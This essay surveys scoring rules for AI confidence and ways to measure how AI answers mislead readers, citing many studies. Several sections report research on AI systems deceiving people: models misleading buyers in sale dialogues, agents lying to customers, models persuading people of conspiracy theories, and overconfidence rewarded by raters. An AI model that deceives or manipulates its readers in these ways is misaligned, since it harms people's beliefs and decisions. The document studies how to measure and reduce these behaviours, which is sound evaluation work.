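Some companies show users a model's answers but not its probabilities. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, show how to estimate a proper score anyway, with one query per question. The method uses interfaces that let a user raise or lower the model's preference for a particular word. To test whether a model's credence in "true" is at least 0.9, the evaluator lowers the preference for "true" by ln 9, or 2.20. The model then answers "true" only if its credence is that high.

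The method works because a proper score is a weighted sum over decision thresholds. For each question, the evaluator picks a threshold T at random between 0 and 1 and asks whether the model's credence reaches it. If the claim is true and the credence is below T, she records 1/T for the log score or 2(1 − T) for the Brier score. If the claim is false and the credence reaches T, she records 1/(1 − T) or 2T. Otherwise she records zero. Over many thresholds, the recorded values average −ln p for the log score and (1 − p)² for the Brier score, which are the correct losses for a credence of p in the truth.

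The records vary a great deal around those averages, and for the log score the variance has no limit. It equals

(1/p) − 1 − (ln p)²

The variance for the Brier score never exceeds 1/3. When confident errors are common, picking more thresholds near 0 and 1 makes the log estimate steadier. Plaud and colleagues recommend a particular distribution for picking them, and the last column follows from their recommendation.

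| Credence in the truth | Variance, Brier | Variance, log | Variance, log, with more extreme thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 78 | 32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.33 | 9,914 | 534 |

Suppose a model gives the truth a credence of 0.0001 on every question. To estimate its log loss with a standard error of 0.1 nats, an evaluator would need nearly a million questions with evenly spread thresholds, or about 53,000 with the recommended ones. For a perfectly calibrated model, the added variance is at most 1. The estimate is therefore least precise for the overconfident models that an evaluator most needs to identify.

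This extra noise comes from the yes-or-no queries. An evaluator who can see the credences calculates each loss exactly. Even with the restriction, the method works well for a less demanding purpose. Plaud and colleagues used it to find a single correction to the confidence of four open models on two sets of questions, and achieved over 98% of the improvement available to someone who could see the probabilities.

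### Letting a model abstain

A model may also decline to answer. If declining earns 0, a model trained on the Brier version of the combined reward should never decline, because the expected reward, p², is positive for any answer with some chance of being right. Under the log version, it should decline whenever that chance is below 0.65. This policy is reasonable, and much better than answering "Paris", but the 0.65 threshold is a by-product of the formula rather than a deliberate choice.

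Kalai and colleagues propose choosing the threshold openly in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argue that models learn to guess because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". In their scheme, the question tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has a chance p of being right expects

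p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is above t. A wrong answer costs 9 if the threshold is 0.9 and 99 if it is 0.99. The penalty is finite at every threshold, but it grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1.

The choice of threshold can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose that on 100 questions one model gets 80 right and 20 wrong, while a more cautious one gets 60 right and 5 wrong and declines to answer the other 35. For simplicity, assume that neither model's behavior changes with the threshold.

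| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Model that always answers | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −100 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −1,900 | −435 |

Ordinary accuracy corresponds to the first row. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that the firm Artificial Analysis introduced in 2025, deducted one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to the second row. A fixed penalty is easy to understand and can't produce an infinite loss. But it suits only users who want an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and it penalizes a mistake made with 51% confidence as much as one made with complete certainty. A hospital whose needs match the third row could choose the wrong model if it relied on scores calculated with the second.

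An evaluator who doesn't know which threshold users need could ask questions at many different thresholds. Suppose she spreads them evenly between 0 and 1. A model with credence q in its answer will answer whenever the threshold is below q, so its average score is

if right: q

if wrong: q + ln(1 − q)

This score is strictly proper and has an unlimited penalty for confident errors, yet it never rewards a deliberate error. If an answer has probability p of being correct, an honest model expects a score of p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is 0 when p is 0, 0.15 when p is 0.5 and 0.67 when p is 0.9. Because the expected score always rises with p, a model can't gain by choosing an answer it thinks is less likely to be correct.

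The log score has two unlimited penalties, one for being certain of a wrong answer and one for giving a right answer zero credence. It fails this test because of the second, which is the only one restricted by the condition that T(p) − F(p) must not exceed λ. Damani and colleagues state their result for bounded scores, but a bounded score isn't necessary, though it is sufficient if the reward for right answers is large enough. A developer who considers confident errors extremely harmful can therefore penalize them without limit and still give the model a reason to answer as well as it can.

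In practice she would still need a cap, which she can get by keeping every question's threshold at or below 0.999. The worst possible score is then about −5.9.

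## Judging an AI assertion by what its readers come to believe

Most AI answers come without a stated credence. A chatbot asked about a drug dose, for example, usually just names a dose. An evaluator needs a credence to score that answer. She can treat the flat assertion as a claim of 100% certainty, take a probability from the model, or find out what readers believe after reading the answer.

### A flat assertion as a credence of 1

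If an unqualified sentence counts as a probability of 100%, its log loss is zero when it is true and infinite when it is false. An assistant that gives the year a band formed as 1987 instead of 1978 then gets the same penalty as one that tells a parent to give a child ten times the right dose of a medicine. The evaluator has in effect adopted the literal listener of the Rational Speech Act model, and the score only labels sentences true or false. Capping the penalty doesn't change this. If the loss is 6.9 nats for every false sentence and zero for every true one, an assistant's average loss is 6.9 times its error rate, so the log score ranks assistants exactly as the Brier score or a count of mistakes would.

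The choice of rule starts to matter when some sentences contain words like "likely", which an evaluator can convert into numbers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled a table of 115 such expressions in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, drawing on older psychology studies and a meta-analysis, with an average of 336 human ratings per expression. The losses below are for a false claim.

| Wording | Average reading | Log loss | Brier loss |
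|---|---|---|---|
| likely | 0.655 | 1.06 | 0.43 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 2.53 | 0.85 |
| certain | 0.962 | 3.27 | 0.93 |
| definite | 0.990 | 4.61 | 0.98 |

Even "certain" averages below 1, so its penalty is finite. At the other end of the scale, "impossible" averages 0.000 and "not possible" averages 0.100. An assistant that wrongly calls something "impossible" therefore gets an infinite log loss, while one that wrongly calls it "not possible" gets 2.30 nats. The Brier losses are 1 and 0.81, a more believable difference between near-synonyms.

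Some extreme values in such tables come from how researchers convert ratings. One of the older studies used a scale from 1 to 7, and Duan and colleagues rescaled it so that 1 became 0 and 7 became 1. A reader who ticked 7 may have meant only "very confident", but she is counted as certain. If the claim is false, her log loss is infinite; if she had ticked 6, it would be 1.79 nats.

The table has no entry for an unqualified sentence. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, compared plain statements with ones that claim certainty, in nine studies with 2,784 people. In the first study, one man in a pub says that a town is 50 miles away, and another says he is certain that a different town is 50 miles away. Of the people who compared the two statements, 58% thought the man who didn't mention certainty was more confident. Teigen and Juanchich suggest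 that listeners can take a claim of certainty as a sign that the matter is disputed, or that the speaker is giving a personal judgment instead of a fact.

Adding "certain" or "certainly" can also change what a sentence means. Most people took "200 lives will be saved" to mean exactly 200, but "it is certain that 200 will be saved" could mean anything from 200 to 600. If 250 people survive, the first sentence is false on the usual reading and the second is true. So a developer who removes "certainly" from an assistant's answers may make readers more confident and may make some true answers false.

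### A probability taken from the model

An evaluator with access to a model's internal probabilities can use those instead of a reader's beliefs, but the two can differ greatly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented case in which a model gives its wrong answer a probability of 0.46, while a person who reads its explanation gives that answer 0.95. The log loss is 0.62 nats for the model and 3.00 for the reader.

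The difference matters most when a model lies. Suppose it gives a false claim a credence of 0.02 but asserts it anyway, and a reader's credence in the claim goes from 0.5 to 0.9. The model's log loss is only 0.02 nats, while the reader's rises by 1.61 nats. Krauss points out that what a liar says doesn't vary with how confident she is, so we should expect the effect on her hearer to be independent of her confidence. The model's probability therefore helps us assess its knowledge, or the damage it could have expected to do, but not the damage it did.

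A model's stated probabilities can also add up to more than 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated each of four possible answers to a question with only one right answer. When the researchers presented the answers as the model's own, the four ratings totaled between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method. If a model gives a wrong answer 90% and its ratings total 250%, the evaluator can use 0.9, for a log loss of 2.30 nats, or divide by the total to get 0.36, for a loss of 0.45 nats.

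The wording of the question put to the model can also produce false extremes. The instructions in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) define 100 as total certainty but 0 as "almost no chance" of being correct. The researchers then divide the reply by 100, which turns "almost no chance" into a credence of exactly zero.

### Measuring readers

Studies of words such as "likely" usually don't quite measure readers' beliefs. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people gave numbers for 14 expressions, estimating how probable the speaker thought the statement was. A reader can take "certain" to mean that the speaker is 96% sure and still be only 70% sure herself.

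People also interpret the same word differently. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), studies have found that "possible" covers probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. If the claim is false, the log loss is 0.19 nats for a reader who believes it at 17% and 2.21 nats for one who believes it at 89%. People also tend to assign a higher probability to the same expression when the event would have more severe consequences.

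Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 participants 40 questions each with an AI system's answers, usually with an explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, and between 50% and 63% of them were right. On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers of the standard explanations gave the right one a higher probability about 60% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

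The wording strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest when the answer began "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure" and highest after "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

This experiment measured belief only after the message, but misleadingness is a change in loss, so belief must also be measured beforehand. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured belief both before and after in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each participant then discussed the theory with an AI system instructed to argue either for or against it, and rated their belief again. A fact-checking program classified 91% of the theories as false.

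The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards. Belief started at 55 on average, rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. For a reader whose belief in a false theory matched these averages, the losses change as follows.

| Direction of the argument | Belief before and after | Change in log loss | Change in Brier loss |
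|---|---|---|---|
| For the theory | 55 to 68.6 | +0.36 | +0.17 |
| Against the theory | 55 to 42.9 | −0.24 | −0.12 |

Under both scores, the misleading conversation did about one and a half times as much harm as the other did good, so the choice of rule hardly matters for typical readers in this experiment.

The same study shows why counting false sentences isn't enough. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points on average. In the first experiment, belief rose by 10.7 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. An evaluator who measures readers' beliefs can detect when a selection of true facts has misled them.

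### Answers of exactly 0 or 100

One participant in the second experiment began with 49% confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. This rose to 99% after the conversation. A second conversation, in which the false claims were rebutted, lowered it to 10%.

The first conversation had a misleadingness of 3.93 nats on the log score and 0.74 on the Brier score. If the person had given a rating of 100 instead of 99, the log figure would have been infinite and the Brier figure 0.76. By Bayes's theorem, the error would also have been permanent, but it is hard to believe that one point on a slider would have made this person impossible to correct. A single conversation moved them from 99% to 10%, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 891 to 1.

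Very large shifts towards the false theories were uncommon. In the first experiment, 7% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued for the theory, and 16% did when it argued against it. Costello and colleagues think the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes. But part of the difference could come from the scale, because someone who starts at 55 can move up only 45 points but down 55. Moving up at least 40 points from there means ending at 95 or higher, so some readers probably did come close to certainty.

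These studies rarely need a special rule for answers of 0 and 100, because they summarize beliefs with measures that stay finite. Costello and colleagues report average changes in points. Steyvers and colleagues report calibration error and how often right answers get higher ratings than wrong ones. Their graphs show many high ratings but don't separate near-certainty from certainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of how people use AI answers that display uncertainty, records confidence on a five-point scale, so computing a log score would first require assigning a probability to the scale's highest rating.

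Herbstritt and Franke had to deal with zeros in their urn experiments. The three people they dropped had each, in at least one case, marked every possible number of red balls as impossible, and all-zero ratings can't be rescaled to add up to 1. They kept everyone else's zeros but averaged them with other people's ratings, which nearly always produces a positive number.

A more principled treatment would account for rounding. On a scale of whole percentages, a reader who answers 0 may have any credence below 0.5%. If the evaluator replaces the 0 with 0.5%, the penalty is the smallest one consistent with the answer, assuming the reader rounded correctly.

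### A thousand readers

Suppose an AI system makes a false claim to 1,000 readers who each give the truth a credence of 0.5. Afterwards, 990 of them give it 0.2 and ten answer zero. A reader who falls to 0.2 loses ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.916 nats. With zeros raised to 0.005, each of the ten loses ln(0.5/0.005) = 4.61, and the average is

0.99 × 0.916 + 0.01 × 4.61 = 0.95

With zeros raised to 10⁻¹⁵, each of the ten loses 33.8 nats instead and the average is 1.25.

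| Score | Average penalty | Share due to the ten readers | Readers at 0.2 who equal one at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log, no cap | infinite | all of it | no number is enough |
| Log, clipped at 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.25 | 27% | 37 |
| Log, clipped at 0.005 | 0.95 | 5% | 5 |
| Brier | 0.39 | 2% | 1.9 |

A second false claim takes all 1,000 readers from 0.5 to 0.15, for an average penalty of 1.20 nats. It is worse than the first if the evaluator clips at 0.005 and better if she clips at 10⁻¹⁵, so the ranking again depends on the cap.

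Without a cap, the result also depends on how many people she asks. If 1% of readers end up assigning zero probability to the truth, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. The average penalty is then 0.92 nats, but otherwise it is infinite. A sample of 1,000 should give a better estimate of the harm, but it will almost certainly include at least one such reader and so give an infinite average, perhaps because one person moved the slider carelessly.

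A developer also gets no credit for improvement when the average penalty is infinite. If she rewords the claim so that only one reader, rather than ten, ends up assigning zero probability to the truth, the average is still infinite.

There are better reasons to pay attention to the most credulous readers. Costello and colleagues found that susceptibility was partly predictable. They estimated that arguing for a theory rather than against it changed belief by 17.5 points among the least persuadable quarter of people and 39.1 points among the most persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less. Developers can therefore foresee that some readers will believe far more than most.

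AI systems may also create some of that trust. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 after it had argued against one. If this trust makes later claims do more damage, it seems fair to hold the speaker partly responsible, as with the swindler who spends years earning trust.

An evaluator can report these readers separately, for example by giving the median change in belief and the share of readers whose belief ended below 1%. In the case above, the median fell from 0.5 to 0.2, and 1% of readers ended at zero. This avoids having to decide how many moderately misled readers count as much as one who is certain of something false.

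### Deception measures that follow a listener

Several recent tests of deception by language models also measure what happens to a listener, and they use bounded measures. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had models hold conversations such as a house sale, in which one side could mislead the other. Another model then estimated the listener's credence in each of k facts, such as whether the house has a garage. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

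[(distance from the truth at the end) − (distance from the truth at the start)] / n

where n is the number of remarks the speaker made. The distance is the sum, over the facts, of the plain difference between credence and truth value, so the result always lies between −k/n and k/n.

Suppose a buyer starts with a credence of 0.5 that a house has no garage, and the seller falsely says it has one. If the buyer's credence in the truth falls to 0.01, the distance rises by 0.49 and the log penalty would rise by 3.91 nats. If it falls to zero, the distance rises by 0.50 and the log penalty would become infinite. Oddly, because misalignment is divided by n, it drops from 0.49 to 0.049 if the seller adds nine harmless remarks, although the buyer believes the same falsehood.

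Deceptive regret, an older measure they also tested, adds up the size of each change in the listener's beliefs and divides by the number of remarks. It can't exceed k. Like Skyrms's measure of information, it doesn't distinguish a move towards the truth from a move away from it.

Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the conversations were. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and 0.74 with deceptive regret, compared with 0.58 to 0.67 for three measures that relied on a model's verdicts about individual remarks. This is good evidence for measuring deception by its effect on the listener. The comparison didn't include a logarithmic version of misalignment, so it can't show whether people's judgments fit a bounded measure better than an unbounded one.

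The plain difference between credence and truth is not a proper scoring rule, so this measure can reward exaggeration. The flaw is harmless in these conversations because the speaker knew the facts, but it could do damage if developers used the measure to train a model that often has to guess.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses a simpler approach. It checks that an AI agent knows what it owes a customer, then records whether the agent lies about it to a simulated customer. Its success and detection rates are shares of the lies told, so neither can exceed 1. An agent that lied once and succeeded would have a higher success rate than one that lied fifty times and succeeded forty times.

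*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measures people's choices rather than their credences. Bilingual participants, 45 for each language paired with English, saw difficult geography questions and the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the AI's answer or look up the answer themselves. When the wording was emphatic, they relied on the AI 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. Earlier work cited in the paper found that people rely even more on answers with no such wording.

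Rathi and colleagues multiply this reliance rate by the share of emphatic answers that are wrong. For GPT-4o in English, that is 0.663 × 0.113 = 0.075, so a reader of an emphatic answer has about a 7.5% chance of relying on a mistake. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, the chance in Japanese is 55%. The participants never saw the answers themselves, so these figures don't account for people noticing that an answer is absurd.

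| Measure | What it records | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment, Abdulhai and colleagues | Change in distance from the truth, per remark | k/n |
| Deceptive regret, Abdulhai and colleagues | Size of changes in belief, per remark | k |
| Success rate, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* | Share of lies that succeed | 1 |
| Overreliance risk, Rathi and colleagues | Chance of relying on a wrong, emphatic answer | 1 |

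Two other recent measures do not show how far a listener's beliefs move. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compares the probability a model gives that its answer is correct with how committed it says it is to defending that answer. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gives models three favorable and three unfavorable facts about a decision, then uses five bounded scores to measure how an institution's goals change the way the models present those facts. The models rarely left facts out, but they often put the favorable ones first or described them more warmly.

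Using a model as the listener is inexpensive, but the model may not respond as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that models interpret the same probability word as meaning a higher probability when they already believe the statement it describes, and that this bias is much larger in models than in people. A model used as the listener may therefore give a misleadingly extreme credence, and the log score would magnify the distortion.

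### The case for weighting extreme errors heavily

1. Readers become more confident when an AI answer sounds more confident.
2. AI systems gain something by sounding sure, so a weak penalty may not stop them.
3. A penalty that rises steeply near certainty can outweigh that gain.
4. Readers who keep some doubt are more likely to check, which protects those with much at stake.
5. So evaluators should weight extreme errors heavily.

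The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues strongly supports the first premise for phrases like "I am sure". Banning such phrases wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because plain statements can be as convincing, so the evaluator has to penalize the belief readers form rather than the wording.

The second premise is plausible. Rathi and colleagues mention a suggestion that models are overconfident partly because the people who rate their answers during training prefer confident ones.

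To test the third argument, suppose a model is 95% sure of a claim and can leave its reader with a credence of either 0.95 or 0.999. Every strictly proper score favors 0.95. On the log score, the more confident message adds an expected loss of 0.148 nats, about 21% of the loss from a credence of 0.5. On the Brier score, it adds 0.0024, about 1% of the loss from a credence of 0.5. A small reward for sounding sure could easily outweigh the Brier penalty. Clipping the log score at 0.005 reduces the added loss to 0.071 nats, which is still a much stronger deterrent than the Brier penalty. The argument therefore supports a steep penalty, but not necessarily an unbounded one.

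A bounded penalty can also change what models do. Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to reduce belief misalignment in the house sales. Its misalignment score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. It also scored lower on the task itself, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

The fourth premise depends on whether readers can check the assertion. When Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, readers became better at judging which answers were right. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because most knew too little to find better ones. A parent who doubts an AI system's advice about a dose can read the label or phone a pharmacist, so doubt is much more useful to her.

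### The case against

1. Most of the harm from AI errors comes from moderate changes in many people's beliefs.
2. A heavy weight on extreme errors lets a few readers outweigh all the others.
3. A model can avoid extreme errors by hedging everything it says.
4. Readers then lose the benefit of right answers.
5. So evaluators should not weight extreme errors heavily.

The average shifts in the conspiracy experiments show that moderate changes in belief are more common, but how much harm they do depends on what readers decide. Suppose 1,000 readers are falsely told that a dangerous dose is safe, and anyone who thinks there is more than a 5% chance of danger phones a pharmacist. The 990 readers who put the chance of danger at 20% all phone, and the ten who put it at zero take the dose. All the harm then comes from those ten, but even when harm is measured by the log score clipped at 10⁻¹⁵, they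 account for only 27% of it.

If the false claim is instead that a museum is open on Mondays, a reader might go unless she thinks the chance that it is closed is above 40%. All 1,000 readers make a wasted trip, and the ten who were certain are no worse off than the rest. Here even the Brier score gives the ten too much weight. The first premise therefore holds for only some errors, and no single weighting suits both kinds.

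Beliefs are an imperfect guide to conduct in other ways too. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. Arguing against the theories changed what people were willing to share much more than arguing for them did, although the changes in belief were similar in size. Krauss likewise allows that a loss of accuracy often, but not always, leads to practical harm.

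The cap on the penalty almost entirely determines whether a few readers outweigh the rest. The second premise is therefore a decisive objection to an infinite penalty but a weak one to a penalty with a modest cap.

Whether the penalty rewards hedging depends on which statements the evaluator scores. Suppose a model's answers are right nine times in ten and its readers start with 0.5 credence in each answer. A flat answer raises their credence to 0.95, and a hedged one raises it to 0.6. If the evaluator adds up misleadingness for the wrong answers only, the average over all answers is 0.23 nats with flat answers and 0.02 with hedged ones, so the model should hedge. If she scores the right answers too, the readers' average log loss is 0.35 nats with flat answers and 0.55 with hedged ones, so the model should not hedge that much.

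This changes if one reader in a hundred treats a flat answer as certain, because the average loss for flat answers is then infinite. A model that is ever wrong should then hedge every answer, provided no reader treats a hedged answer as certain. If probabilities are clipped at 10⁻¹⁵, the average loss is 0.38, and flat answers are better again. A steep penalty therefore doesn't have to reward excessive hedging, as long as it has a limit and the evaluator gives credit for informing people.

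Refusing to answer has a more obvious drawback. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as current methods allow. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, it loses 39 right answers to avoid 23 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 1.7 times as much harm as a right one does good, which is more plausible for drug doses than for museum opening hours.
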